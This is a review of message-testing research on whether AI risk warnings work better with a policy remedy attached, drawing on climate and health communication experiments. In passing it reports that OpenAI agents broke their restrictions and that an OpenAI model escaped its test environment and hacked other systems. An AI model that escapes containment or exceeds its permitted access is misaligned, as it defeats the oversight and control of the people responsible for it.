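# Experiments that pair warnings about AI with policy solutions

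## Threats, remedies and how a message test works

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) differ in whether they propose anything. Scientists, politicians and heads of AI companies have warned that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Some stop there, and others go on to name a policy that would reduce the danger. Researchers compare such messages by experiment: they show different versions to different people and then ask what those people believe, support and intend to do. Two short invented messages show the contrast. The first reads:

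> AI companies are building systems that their own engineers do not fully understand. Within a few years such a system could slip out of human control, or help a terrorist make a new virus, and millions of people could die.

The second begins with the same words and continues:

> Congress can lower this risk. It can require a federal licence for the most powerful AI models and refuse one to any company that cannot show its model is safe.

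A threat-only message describes a danger without naming anything that anyone could do about it. A paired message gives the same warning and adds a remedy, meaning a concrete policy against the danger.

Messages that only warn of a threat and messages that pair the threat with a remedy both circulate in public. The best-known threat-only message on AI is probably the one-sentence statement of 2023, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The statement's hundreds of prominent signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but proposed no policy. In September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published a message with both parts, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It recounts how AI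 agents at OpenAI broke the restrictions on them, warns of bioweapons that might kill tens of millions, and lists what a new bill would do in response.

### The remedies

Under licensing, a company must get government approval before it develops or releases a powerful AI model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, distinguishes a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. The argument for requiring a development licence, the stricter option, is that thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before release. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval at three points: before training, before a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and before outside software can connect to it. It draws comparisons with the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power.

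In pre-release safety testing, examiners check a model for dangerous behaviour before the public can use it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No one could deploy such a model unless its developer joined a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over the material the department asked for. The bill sets no pass mark, so a bad result would not by itself stop a release. Other proposals combine testing with the power to refuse approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites an earlier framework from the same two senators that makes testing a condition of a licence. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models but still arguing over who would run the tests, as Stan (2026) reported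 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Compute limits cap the amount of calculation used to train a model. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Their ban would start at one hundredth of the scale at which the Senate bill would require testing, and some models already public in 2025 exceeded it. Two messages that both promise "limits on AI" could therefore describe very different policies.

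An international treaty binds states to common restrictions on AI and gives them ways to check on one another. In the version from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China lead a coalition that tracks AI chips, inspects their use and restricts some research.

A pause stops development of the most advanced AI for a set time or until some condition holds. The pause in the Sanders bill lasts until a federal regulator has written safety rules.

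That bill also shows how hard it is to separate remedies outside the laboratory. It would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and pause advanced development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before release, and it would direct officials to seek international agreements. News reports have put different parts of the package first. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, led with the ban and a new federal agency, while Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a permit system. If readers of either article changed their minds, it would be hard to tell which remedy was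 responsible.

### Random assignment and the control arm

The simplest way to test a message is to question an audience before and after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports such a survey from a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk (roughly, human extinction or something as final) from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the rise came from the talk, the conversation after it, or answering the same question twice.

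Random assignment deals with most of this. A computer randomly places each participant in one of several groups, called arms, and each arm gets a different message. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), for example, every participant had an equal chance of landing in any arm, which left the arms slightly uneven in size. Random assignment spreads age, party and existing worry about AI roughly evenly across the arms, along with traits that nobody measured. If responses then differ between arms by more than chance would explain, the messages are the likely cause.

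People in the control group get no message, or one on an unrelated subject. Their answers show roughly how the other participants would have answered without the message being tested.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly the structure that a test of remedies needs. All participants talked with a chatbot that tried to change their views. In the second study, one group got no warning beforehand, another got a general warning, and a third got the general warning plus information about the chatbot's motives. The last two groups both had the warning, so the difference between them measures the effect of the added information. A test of remedies could make the same comparison with a policy in place of that information.

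Campaigners often work with focus groups instead. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women. The script covered present harms, such as lost jobs, then future catastrophe, then six remedies, including federal testing and a compulsory "kill switch". For the second round, Engagious replaced warnings from company heads with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Listeners in that round found catastrophe much more plausible than those in the first. But the script also changed in other ways, and Engagious did not assign listeners to versions at random, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

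In the first round, respondents backed all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The dial tests had no group that heard only the dangers, so nobody can say what the remedies added.

### What researchers measure

Perceived threat is how likely and how severe a person thinks the danger is. People can take a question about "concern" to mean either worry or likelihood, so the research group Rethink Priorities asked about each separately when it polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. It also estimated that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty years. Other researchers average several answers into a score. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, participants rated three statements from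 1 to 7, including one that AI may harm future generations.

Response efficacy is the belief that a remedy would work if it were adopted. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is settled and nothing people do will change it. Someone who scores high on response efficacy may still be a fatalist, because they may be convinced that a treaty would work but that no government will ever sign one.

Advocates usually care most about policy support. Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and estimated that 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no. For a pause on some AI research, 51% were in favour and 25% against. A message has to raise support above these baselines, and a higher baseline leaves less room to do so. When nearly everyone already agrees, a message cannot raise support much, which is called a ceiling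 effect.

Action means what people do, such as signing a petition or writing to a legislator. Most surveys measure only what people say they will do. For example, Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, asked 1,200 Americans whether they intended to read or talk more about AI risk.

A remedy may not change all of these outcomes in the same direction. It could make people more willing to support a law but less alarmed, and a study that measured only support would miss the drop in alarm.

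### A worked example

Suppose researchers assign people at random to four arms. The control arm reads about an unrelated subject. A second arm reads the invented warning from the start of this section, a third reads only the proposal for a licence, and a fourth reads both. Everyone then rates their support for licensing from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). This is a 2×2 design: it crosses two factors, threat and remedy, each either present or absent. The invented average scores are:

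| | No remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| **Threat** | 4.4 | 5.0 |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the threat. The warning raises support by 0.4 points without a remedy (4.4 − 4.0) and by 0.7 points with one (5.0 − 4.3). The average of the two, 0.55, is the overall effect of the threat.

Comparing the columns gives the effect of the remedy in the same way. It adds 4.3 − 4.0 = 0.3 points on its own and 5.0 − 4.4 = 0.6 points after a warning, so its overall effect is the average, 0.45 points.

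The interaction is the difference between those two remedy effects:

(5.0 − 4.4) − (4.3 − 4.0) = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3

In this example, the remedy raises support twice as much when a threat precedes it. If the paired message had scored 4.7, the interaction would have been zero, because the separate gains of 0.4 and 0.3 would have added up. A paired score of 4.5 would make the interaction −0.2, but the remedy would still have added 0.1 to the 4.4 that the warning achieved alone. The remedy reduces support only if the paired score falls below 4.4. A ceiling effect can also produce a negative interaction, when the warning has already moved most people near the top of the scale.

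In real data, each arm's average has some chance error. The interaction combines the errors of all four averages, so measuring it well takes far more participants than measuring the difference between two arms. Readers in the remedy-only arm also get a slight warning, because a proposal to license AI suggests that AI is dangerous.

Many studies skip the middle two arms and compare a paired message with no message. In the example that gives 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0, a healthy effect, but one that contains the threat's separate gain (0.4), the remedy's separate gain (0.3) and the interaction (0.3). Nothing in the two scores reveals the split. The same result is compatible with quite different facts about the remedy, depending on what the warning would have done alone:

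| Control | Threat-only | Paired | Paired minus control | Paired minus threat-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

In the top row the remedy helps, in the middle row it does nothing, and in the bottom row it reduces the warning's effect. A study with only a control arm and a paired arm would show the same positive effect in all three cases.

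A medical trial shows how the choice of comparison can matter. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared AI-written messages with existing expert material and with no message. Every message raised people's intention to take a stool test and to have a colonoscopy more than no message did. For the stool test, the AI messages raised intent by about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of the spread of answers, used to compare results across different scales), and the expert material raised it by 0.35. For colonoscopy, the AI messages did no better than the expert material. If the trial had compared the AI messages only with no message, they would have seemed to be an improvement for both tests.

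The most important comparison for AI warnings is between a warning paired with a policy remedy and the same warning alone. There are three views about the result. One is that the remedy helps, because people who see a workable solution are more willing to support it and less likely to give up. Another is that the remedy weakens the warning, because people who dislike the policy or find it reassuring come to see the danger as smaller. The third is that the remedy changes little, because most of the persuasion comes from the warning or because people already favoured regulation before reading the message.

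## The case that a warning needs a remedy

People try to get rid of fear. Someone alarmed by a message about AI can try to reduce the danger, or can decide that it is exaggerated and think about something else. Supporters of pairing warnings with remedies argue that a warning alone pushes readers towards denial, because it gives them nothing to do about the danger. The argument comes from research on health campaigns, and two of the most directly relevant experiments are about climate change.

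### How fear can lead to denial

Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, splits a person's response to a warning into two judgements. In the threat appraisal, people ask how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. In the coping appraisal, they ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) and what drawbacks it would have for them. A smoker who accepts that lung cancer kills and that she is at risk still won't try to quit if she thinks the damage is done or that she couldn't last a week without cigarettes.

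The communication researcher Kim Witte built on this theory in her 1992 extended parallel process model, which adds an account of people who are frightened and see no way out. In the model, a reader who judges the threat trivial or remote loses interest and never considers the remedy. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid, and the fear leads her to consider whether anything can be done. If she believes that a remedy works and that she can use it, she deals with the danger itself by looking for information and making plans, which Witte called danger control. If she sees no such remedy, she manages her fear instead. In this state, called fear control, people avoid the subject, play down the risk or reject the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) explains.

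Making a danger sound worse can backfire, because readers' responses depend on the balance between perceived threat and perceived efficacy. If readers grow more afraid while their confidence in the remedy stays the same, some will switch from danger control to fear control.

In the invented four-arm experiment of the previous section, the warning alone raised average support for licensing from 4.0 to 4.4. If Witte is right, a frightening enough warning with no remedy could leave support at 4.0 or lower it. If support fell to 3.8 and the other scores stayed the same, the interaction would be (5.0 − 3.8) − (4.3 − 4.0) = 0.9, three times as large as before. The remedy would then both win some support of its own and prevent the warning from reducing support.

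A remedy might also make the danger more believable, since people have less reason to deny a danger when they see a way out. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* reports a test of four messages that varied in how much threat and efficacy they conveyed. Only the message high in both significantly raised young people's perceived threat from e-cigarettes. The effect was small and barely significant (p = 0.045), so it is weak evidence that the remedy helped, but there was no sign that the remedy made the danger seem smaller.

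Health researchers broadly agree that it helps to tell people how they can deal with a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses in support, each pooling the results of many studies. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes a review of sixty years of research, in which Ruiter and colleagues concluded that messages that built people's confidence in the response changed behaviour more than messages meant to frighten them.

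An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, applies Witte's model to AI. It argues that policymakers who think AI is very dangerous but have little confidence in regulators or in expert consensus will put off decisions or make only symbolic gestures. The essay presents no data of its own.

Some climate data fit the idea of fear control. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a test of climate messages on more than 59,000 participants in 63 countries. Dire messages made people more willing to share climate information, but they reduced policy support among sceptics and lowered participation in a tree-planting task. This shows that alarming messages can backfire, but not whether including a remedy would have prevented it.

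*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 418 British participants from the same project. People who felt more fearful at the time of the survey supported climate policies more, and people who felt more dread supported them less. The researchers suggest that dread is fear intense enough to demotivate people, as in Witte's model. However, they compared people who already differed in mood, and they asked about general feelings, not feelings about the climate. Fear and dread are also closely related, so their opposite effects could be an artefact of putting both into one statistical model. All ten emotions in the survey, together with gender, explained only about 5% of the variation in policy support.

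### Risks, solutions and a call to action

Kotcher, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Advocacy messages about climate and health are more effective*, ran one of the largest experiments to vary solutions separately from risks. They recruited 7,596 American adults, with quotas to match the national population. They built messages from three kinds of information: a way climate change harms health, a climate solution and its health benefits, and a call to political action. The different versions of each part gave 360 possible messages.

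The experiment was a choice-based conjoint, in which participants choose between versions of a message. Because the parts of the message vary independently, researchers can estimate from these choices how much each part contributes, without showing anyone all 360 versions. The aim was to find which messages would most motivate people to contact their member of Congress.

Each kind of information made messages more motivating, and solutions contributed the most. In a later review of the field, Uppalapati, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, add that messages with all three kinds did substantially better than those with only one or two. Rutgers University's *Study Identifies Messages Most Likely to Inspire Americans to Act* gives the best and worst version of each part:

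| Part of the message | Most motivating | Least motivating |
|---|---|---|
| Health risk | Poor air quality | Extreme heat |
| Solution | A move to clean energy | Healthy food |
| Call to action | Many people are already taking action | Policymakers will respond once they learn what the public wants |

Republicans and Democrats ranked the messages in much the same order, but the researchers expected Democrats to respond more strongly to each one.

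This is encouraging for anyone deciding whether to add a remedy to a warning, and the sample is large. But participants were judging which messages would motivate them, and people are not always good at predicting that. They may choose a message because it is more pleasant to read or seems more complete. The experiment did not measure whether people who read about a solution supported a policy more, or wrote to Congress more often, than people who read only about the risk.

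The solutions were also unusually attractive. Participants read that clean energy would improve people's health, which is a reason to want it even for someone who doubts it would do much about the climate. The side benefits may therefore explain the result as much as response efficacy does. Licensing AI models offers no side benefit as tangible as cleaner air, so a message about it would have to rely much more on the claim that licensing would prevent a catastrophe.

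Other research on climate and health gives only patchy support. Campbell, Uppalapati and colleagues (2023), in *Communication research to improve engagement with climate change and human health*, thought there were too few studies for a meta-analysis. A systematic review, *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (2026), found that in non-randomised studies, people's intentions to take part in climate advocacy rose after health messages, but that randomised trials generally found no difference between the messages they compared. Those trials tested the effect of presenting climate change as a health issue, so they do not contradict Kotcher and colleagues on solutions, though they do suggest that advocacy intentions are hard to shift.

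### A hopeful or a hopeless ending

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer came closer to comparing a warning with and without a remedy in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). In the first of two experiments, 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley read a news article about global warming. Every version opened with the same facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half the students read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technologies to reduce carbon emissions.

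The researchers had also measured how strongly each student believed the world is just. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* quotes one statement the students rated: "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice." Among students with a strong belief in a just world, the hopeless ending increased scepticism about climate change and the hopeful ending reduced it. Students with a weak belief did not show this pattern.

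To explain the result, Feinberg and Willer argue that many people rely on the belief that the world is orderly and that people mostly get what they deserve. A story in which global warming ruins the lives of children who did nothing to cause it contradicts that belief. Readers can protect the belief by deciding that the story is false. If the article ends with a solution, the children may still be spared, and readers can accept the facts about warming without giving up the idea that the world is fair.

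Students with a strong just-world belief in the first experiment may have differed from the others in other ways, such as their politics. The second experiment dealt with this by manipulating the belief itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". All of them saw alarming videos about global warming. Those whose sentences affirmed justice ended up more sceptical about warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions. This supports the just-world explanation, but the experiment did not vary the remedy.

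The samples were very small for conclusions of this kind. If the 97 students divided evenly by article and by strength of belief, each of the four groups would have had about 24 people. With groups that size, an interaction has to reach roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant by the usual test. Effects that large are rare in message experiments, so a significant result from so few people is likely to overstate the true effect, if there is one.

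Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. With two colleagues, they proposed replications with a total of 6,860 participants, about seventy times as many as in the first experiment. Their plan, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), described the original studies as underpowered (too small to detect realistic effects reliably) and noted that public opinion on climate change had since shifted. They also acknowledged that psychologists disagree about whether dire messages and solutions interact to raise or lower belief in climate change. The 2011 result is better treated as a hypothesis than an established finding.

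Even a successful replication of the original design would leave open whether a warning about AI needs a remedy. The hopeful ending replaced the apocalyptic one, so students who read about solutions also read less about disaster, and either change could have reduced their scepticism. Feinberg and Willer concluded that less dire messages might work better, which is different advice from keeping the warning and adding a remedy. The solutions in the article included technologies but no law that readers could support or oppose, and the main outcome was belief in global warming.

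### From quitting smoking to passing a law

A threat-only message can work well when people already know what to do. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* (Hayashi, Foreman and colleagues, 2019) analysed the responses of 100 students with driving licences. Some watched a one-minute film in which a young woman texts at the wheel and her car collides with another, endangering the other driver's children. The others watched a car advertisement. Students who saw the crash were more willing to wait before answering a text and intended to text less while driving. The film did not need to spell out a remedy because drivers already know how to put down a phone.

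A reader who worries about AI has no equivalent. She can't license a model or sign a treaty. For the health theories to apply to her, she must believe that the policy would work, that the government would adopt and enforce it, and that public pressure could affect whether it did. She must also believe either that her own effort counts or that enough other people will join in. Researchers call this confidence in what a group can achieve "collective efficacy."

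Reducing the risk from AI is much harder for an individual than quitting smoking, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that quitting would halve a smoker's risk of disease and that she has a 60% chance of managing it. Trying to quit would then reduce her expected risk by 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Now suppose that a licensing law would halve the risk from AI and that Congress has a 20% chance of passing and enforcing it. The expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, but almost none of it depends on what any one reader does. If a reader's letter to Congress raised the chance of success by one in a million, it would reduce the expected risk by one part in two million.

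Anyone who made that calculation would see little point in writing. But people do vote and sign petitions, so many of them evidently think about politics differently. They may ask what "we" can do, or feel that they ought to play their part. In the experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, the best call to action told people that most Americans supported the solution and that many were already acting on it. It did better than telling them that policymakers were already responding to the public, or that policymakers would respond once they knew what people wanted. For a remedy that only governments can adopt, evidence that other people support it may matter more than assurances about politicians.

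Making a danger feel more personal may discourage political action. Uppalapati and colleagues describe a study by Levine and Kline (2017) in which Americans who read that climate change threatened their own health became more concerned about it but less willing to sign a petition asking politicians to end fossil fuel extraction. Levine and Kline suggest that thinking about their own vulnerability made people feel less able to spare time or effort for politics. If so, a vivid warning about AI could increase people's sense of threat while reducing the political action needed to pass a law.

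Mentioning a policy doesn't guarantee that readers will think it would work, either. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment that crossed high and low threat with high and low efficacy, with about 370 people in its main analyses. The text meant to convey high efficacy made people more confident that they could take precautions, but not that the precautions would work. The more threatening article raised perceived threat slightly, and intentions to follow the precautions were practically the same after either article (57.99 and 58.12). Because the text didn't make the precautions seem more effective, the experiment could not properly test the effect of a convincing remedy.

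The same thing could easily happen in an AI study. Telling readers that Congress can require a licence gives them little reason to think that a licence would stop a dangerous system. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* argues that American oversight of railways, electricity and nuclear power worked where the harms were easy to see, government could enforce rules at a central point, and a permanent expert body oversaw the industry. A fuller message could draw on these conditions and explain, for example, who would test AI models and how officials could stop a company from releasing one that failed. Researchers would still need to ask readers afterwards whether they believed it.

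How much this matters depends on which outcome an experiment measures. A reader can say in a survey that she supports licensing if she simply thinks the policy is worth having, and she loses nothing if Congress never passes it. The health theories can therefore explain a rise in policy support without assuming anything about collective efficacy. She has to think adoption is a real possibility to become less fatalistic. She probably also needs some sense that her effort, or the effort of people like her, makes a difference before she will spend an evening writing to her senator.

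## The case that a remedy weakens the warning

A remedy can make a danger feel manageable, so people may worry less and do less about it. This effect is called reassurance. People who dislike a remedy may also doubt the danger it is meant to address. For example, someone who distrusts government may decide that AI isn't so dangerous after hearing that its dangers justify requiring companies to get a federal licence to build it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, then at Duke University's business school, called this solution aversion.

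Reassurance and solution aversion are easy to confuse because both leave a reader less alarmed than the warning alone would have. Reassurance depends on the reader believing that the remedy will work, while solution aversion depends on her not wanting it. If the problem is reassurance, the campaigner's message should make clear that nobody has adopted the remedy yet. That won't help with aversion, which may require a different remedy.

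### Good news about emissions

In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in forty years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, asked whether this news would encourage people to do more about climate change. In their first study, of 574 people, those with stronger negative emotions were much more motivated to reduce climate change and also felt more able to make a difference. Hope was much more weakly related to both.

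In the main experiment, 431 participants each read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing global emissions. Compared with readers of the pessimistic message, readers of the optimistic one felt less at risk from climate change, less distressed about it and less motivated to help reduce it. In Hornsey and Fielding's analysis, the optimistic message lowered the sense of risk, which reduced distress, which in turn reduced motivation. The optimistic message did not make people feel more able to make a difference, although advocates of hopeful messages had predicted it would.

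The experiment supports the first step in that path better than the later ones. Because the researchers randomly assigned the messages, the messages probably caused the difference in perceived risk. They did not separately manipulate distress, so something else about the messages might have changed people's motivation.

In their paper's subtitle, Hornsey and Fielding say that focusing on progress "weakens mitigation motivation", but this is true only in comparison with the pessimistic message. As they acknowledge, the optimistic message did no worse than the neutral one, leaving motivation about the same. The pessimistic message increased motivation, but its advantage was small. The study could still have missed a modest harm from the optimistic message. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had about 144 people, and a difference between two of them would have to reach about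 0.23 standard deviations to be statistically significant.

The pessimistic message did not make people feel less able to help, either. That fits Witte's model, in which fear leads to denial only when people doubt they can deal with the danger.

None of the three messages proposed a policy, so the experiment provides only limited evidence about remedies. Telling readers that "progress is being made" suggests that the danger is shrinking without their help, while telling them that "this law would work if Congress passed it" implies that the danger will remain unless the law is passed.

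The previous section's invented licensing law shows how much this matters. The law would halve the risk from AI. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If she learns that the law is already in force, she should lower her estimate to 5%. If she learns only that it has a 20% chance of passing Congress, her estimate should fall to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%. She is slightly less worried, with good reason, and most of the remaining risk comes from the case in which the law fails. A small drop in perceived threat after a paired message is therefore not proof of complacency.

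Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, compared a message about the harms of climate change alone with others that stressed, for example, that political action would work. These messages are closer to the conditional kind, and the comparison is much closer to a test of remedies than one that uses good news about emissions.

### A technical fix and real money

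A remedy should reassure people most when it seems to make any other effort unnecessary. Solar radiation management could seem to do this, because it would cool the planet without cutting carbon emissions. It would reflect some sunlight away, for instance by brightening clouds over the sea. Critics worry that hearing about it would make people less willing to cut emissions. They call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance, where insured people may take less care to avoid a loss.

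Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, looked for this effect in 2,284 Americans, whom they recruited online with quotas for a representative sample. Everyone read three short texts on current topics. Two of these, on abortion and gene editing, were the same for all. The third differed by arm:

- 910 people read about climate change and then about solar radiation management, including its risks.
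- 678 people read the same introduction to climate change and then about ordinary ways to cut emissions.
- 696 people read about racism and nothing about the climate.

The mixture of topics hid the purpose of the study, so that participants could not easily guess which answers the researchers were hoping for.

Participants earned 10 pence for each correct answer to a question about a text, up to 30 pence. They could keep this money or give some of it to one of three charities, including one that worked on climate change. They also saw links to three real petitions, one of them on the climate, and the researchers recorded who clicked. Finally, participants rated their support for a carbon tax and how likely they were to cut their own emissions in the next year.

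| | Racism text | Climate and emissions cuts | Climate and solar radiation management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average climate donation, counting non-donors as zero | 3.2p | 3.3p | 3.4p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

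None of the five outcomes differed significantly between people who read about solar radiation management and people who read about racism. The result closest to a moral hazard was slightly lower support for a carbon tax among those who read about solar radiation management (p = 0.083, against a preset threshold of 0.01).

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects outside a range that researchers consider negligible. The tests ruled out increases or decreases of at least 5 percentage points in the share of people giving to the climate charity, 1.3 pence in the average donation and 6 points in petition clicks. They also ruled out changes of about 0.2 points (roughly 0.15 standard deviations) on the two five-point scales.

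This is good evidence against a large moral hazard, and better than most evidence in the debate because it includes what people did with their own money. But its limits still allow for effects that could matter. Only about 15% of participants gave to the climate charity, so a drop of 5 percentage points would mean losing a third of the donors. Many messages have effects smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, and the tests could have missed a reassurance effect that small.

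The two climate arms described the problem in the same way but offered different remedies. People who read about emissions cuts scored an average of 3.45 on intention to cut their own emissions, compared with 3.25 for people who read about solar radiation management. Going by the published averages, spreads and group sizes, that gap is about 2.8 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one as large about once in 200 tries. It may still be a fluke, because the table allows several such comparisons. If it is real, the text on emissions cuts probably raised intentions, since people who read about solar radiation management scored almost the same as people who read about racism.

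Both climate texts covered more than the danger, so the experiment can't show whether a warning alone would have worked better than one paired with solar radiation management. The main outcomes also didn't include perceived threat, so they might have missed people feeling a little safer but behaving just as before.

Earlier experiments on the subject had mixed results. According to a summary by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, with the size of the reduction depending on how geoengineering was described. Cherry and colleagues found in 2021 that information about solar radiation management increased support for a national carbon tax, and Merk and colleagues found a similar increase among Germans in 2015. Fairbrother found no effect on willingness to pay taxes in 2016. One explanation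 for the increases is that such a drastic remedy makes the problem look worse. If so, a proposal to ban superintelligence might alarm people more than a proposal to test models.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People who believe in climate change are more likely to support policies against it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found this among Democrats, independents and Republicans, though the link was weakest among Democrats. The natural explanation is that belief leads to support, but as the researchers point out, opposition to the policies might reduce belief. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

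Campbell and Kay tried to separate them by changing the policy. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their experiment on climate change, in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some participants then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The choice of policy made no difference among Democrats.

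Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. In an experiment on violent home break-ins, the proposed solution was either looser or tighter gun laws. When it was looser laws, people with liberal views on gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. Solution aversion is therefore not limited to conservatives or to climate change, at least in these experiments.

The gap of 33 percentage points among Republicans is very large for a change of a few sentences, and the samples were small. Campbell and Kay ran three experiments with 120 to 188 participants each. Even if the climate experiment was the largest and half its participants were Republicans, only about 47 Republicans would have read each version. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about 15 to 51 points. According to Duke Today, the researchers wanted further work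 with larger samples.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of the two policies, because both groups of Republicans read about a remedy. If 55% of Republicans would have accepted the estimate with no policy attached, then regulation reduced belief by 33 points and the free-market policy had no effect, which is a reason to leave regulation out of a warning. If only 22% would have accepted it, then regulation had no effect and the free-market policy increased belief by 33 points, which is a reason to add a remedy that the audience likes. Any figure between 22% and 55% would also fit the result.

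The gap could also come from distrust of the source rather than dislike of the remedy. A Republican who sees a warning attached to a carbon tax may conclude that its author is a Democrat with an agenda and trust the figures less. In that case, the warning would need a different messenger.

### Later experiments with welcome and unwelcome remedies

Evidence from later work on conservatives is mixed. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Graham Dixon of Ohio State University discussed a study he co-wrote on messages that appeal to conservative values. The study concluded that highlighting free-market solutions made conservatives more accepting of climate change. This agrees with Campbell and Kay, but it is more direct evidence that a welcome remedy helps than that an unwelcome one hurts.

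Zhou (2016) got a much less encouraging result. He asked Republicans to read a paragraph that linked climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or preparation for natural disasters. Messages that went against the party line on climate change made them more opposed to government action and less willing to act themselves. The free-market paragraph was supposed to suit Republican values, so framing the issue to fit an audience's values may not be enough. But Zhou varied the theme of the whole message instead of keeping the warning constant and changing the policy after it, so this is not a direct replication.

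An experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues suggests that a remedy that doesn't put people off can still make them less worried about the problem. They compared reactions to climate action by private companies and by government. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021), conservatives and moderates thought the private efforts feasible and effective, which increased their support for cutting emissions. But reading about the efforts also made them less concerned about climate change, which reduced their support for government policies and cancelled out the first effect.

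The people who became less concerned were the ones who liked the remedy, so reassurance can explain the drop but solution aversion can't. The messages were well suited to reassure people because they described things companies were already doing. For AI, the equivalent would be a warning followed by news of voluntary safety tests. Such a message might please people who dislike regulation and make them see less need for a law.

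Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested a warning with no remedy, which many of these experiments leave out. They asked 2,453 American adults to read an opinion piece by a fictional scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version, the scientist only described the dangers. In the other two, he also proposed a law, either an uncontroversial one to inform the public about the dangers or a more controversial one that would impose requirements. For flu, the uncontroversial proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the more controversial one was to require every American to get a flu shot each year.

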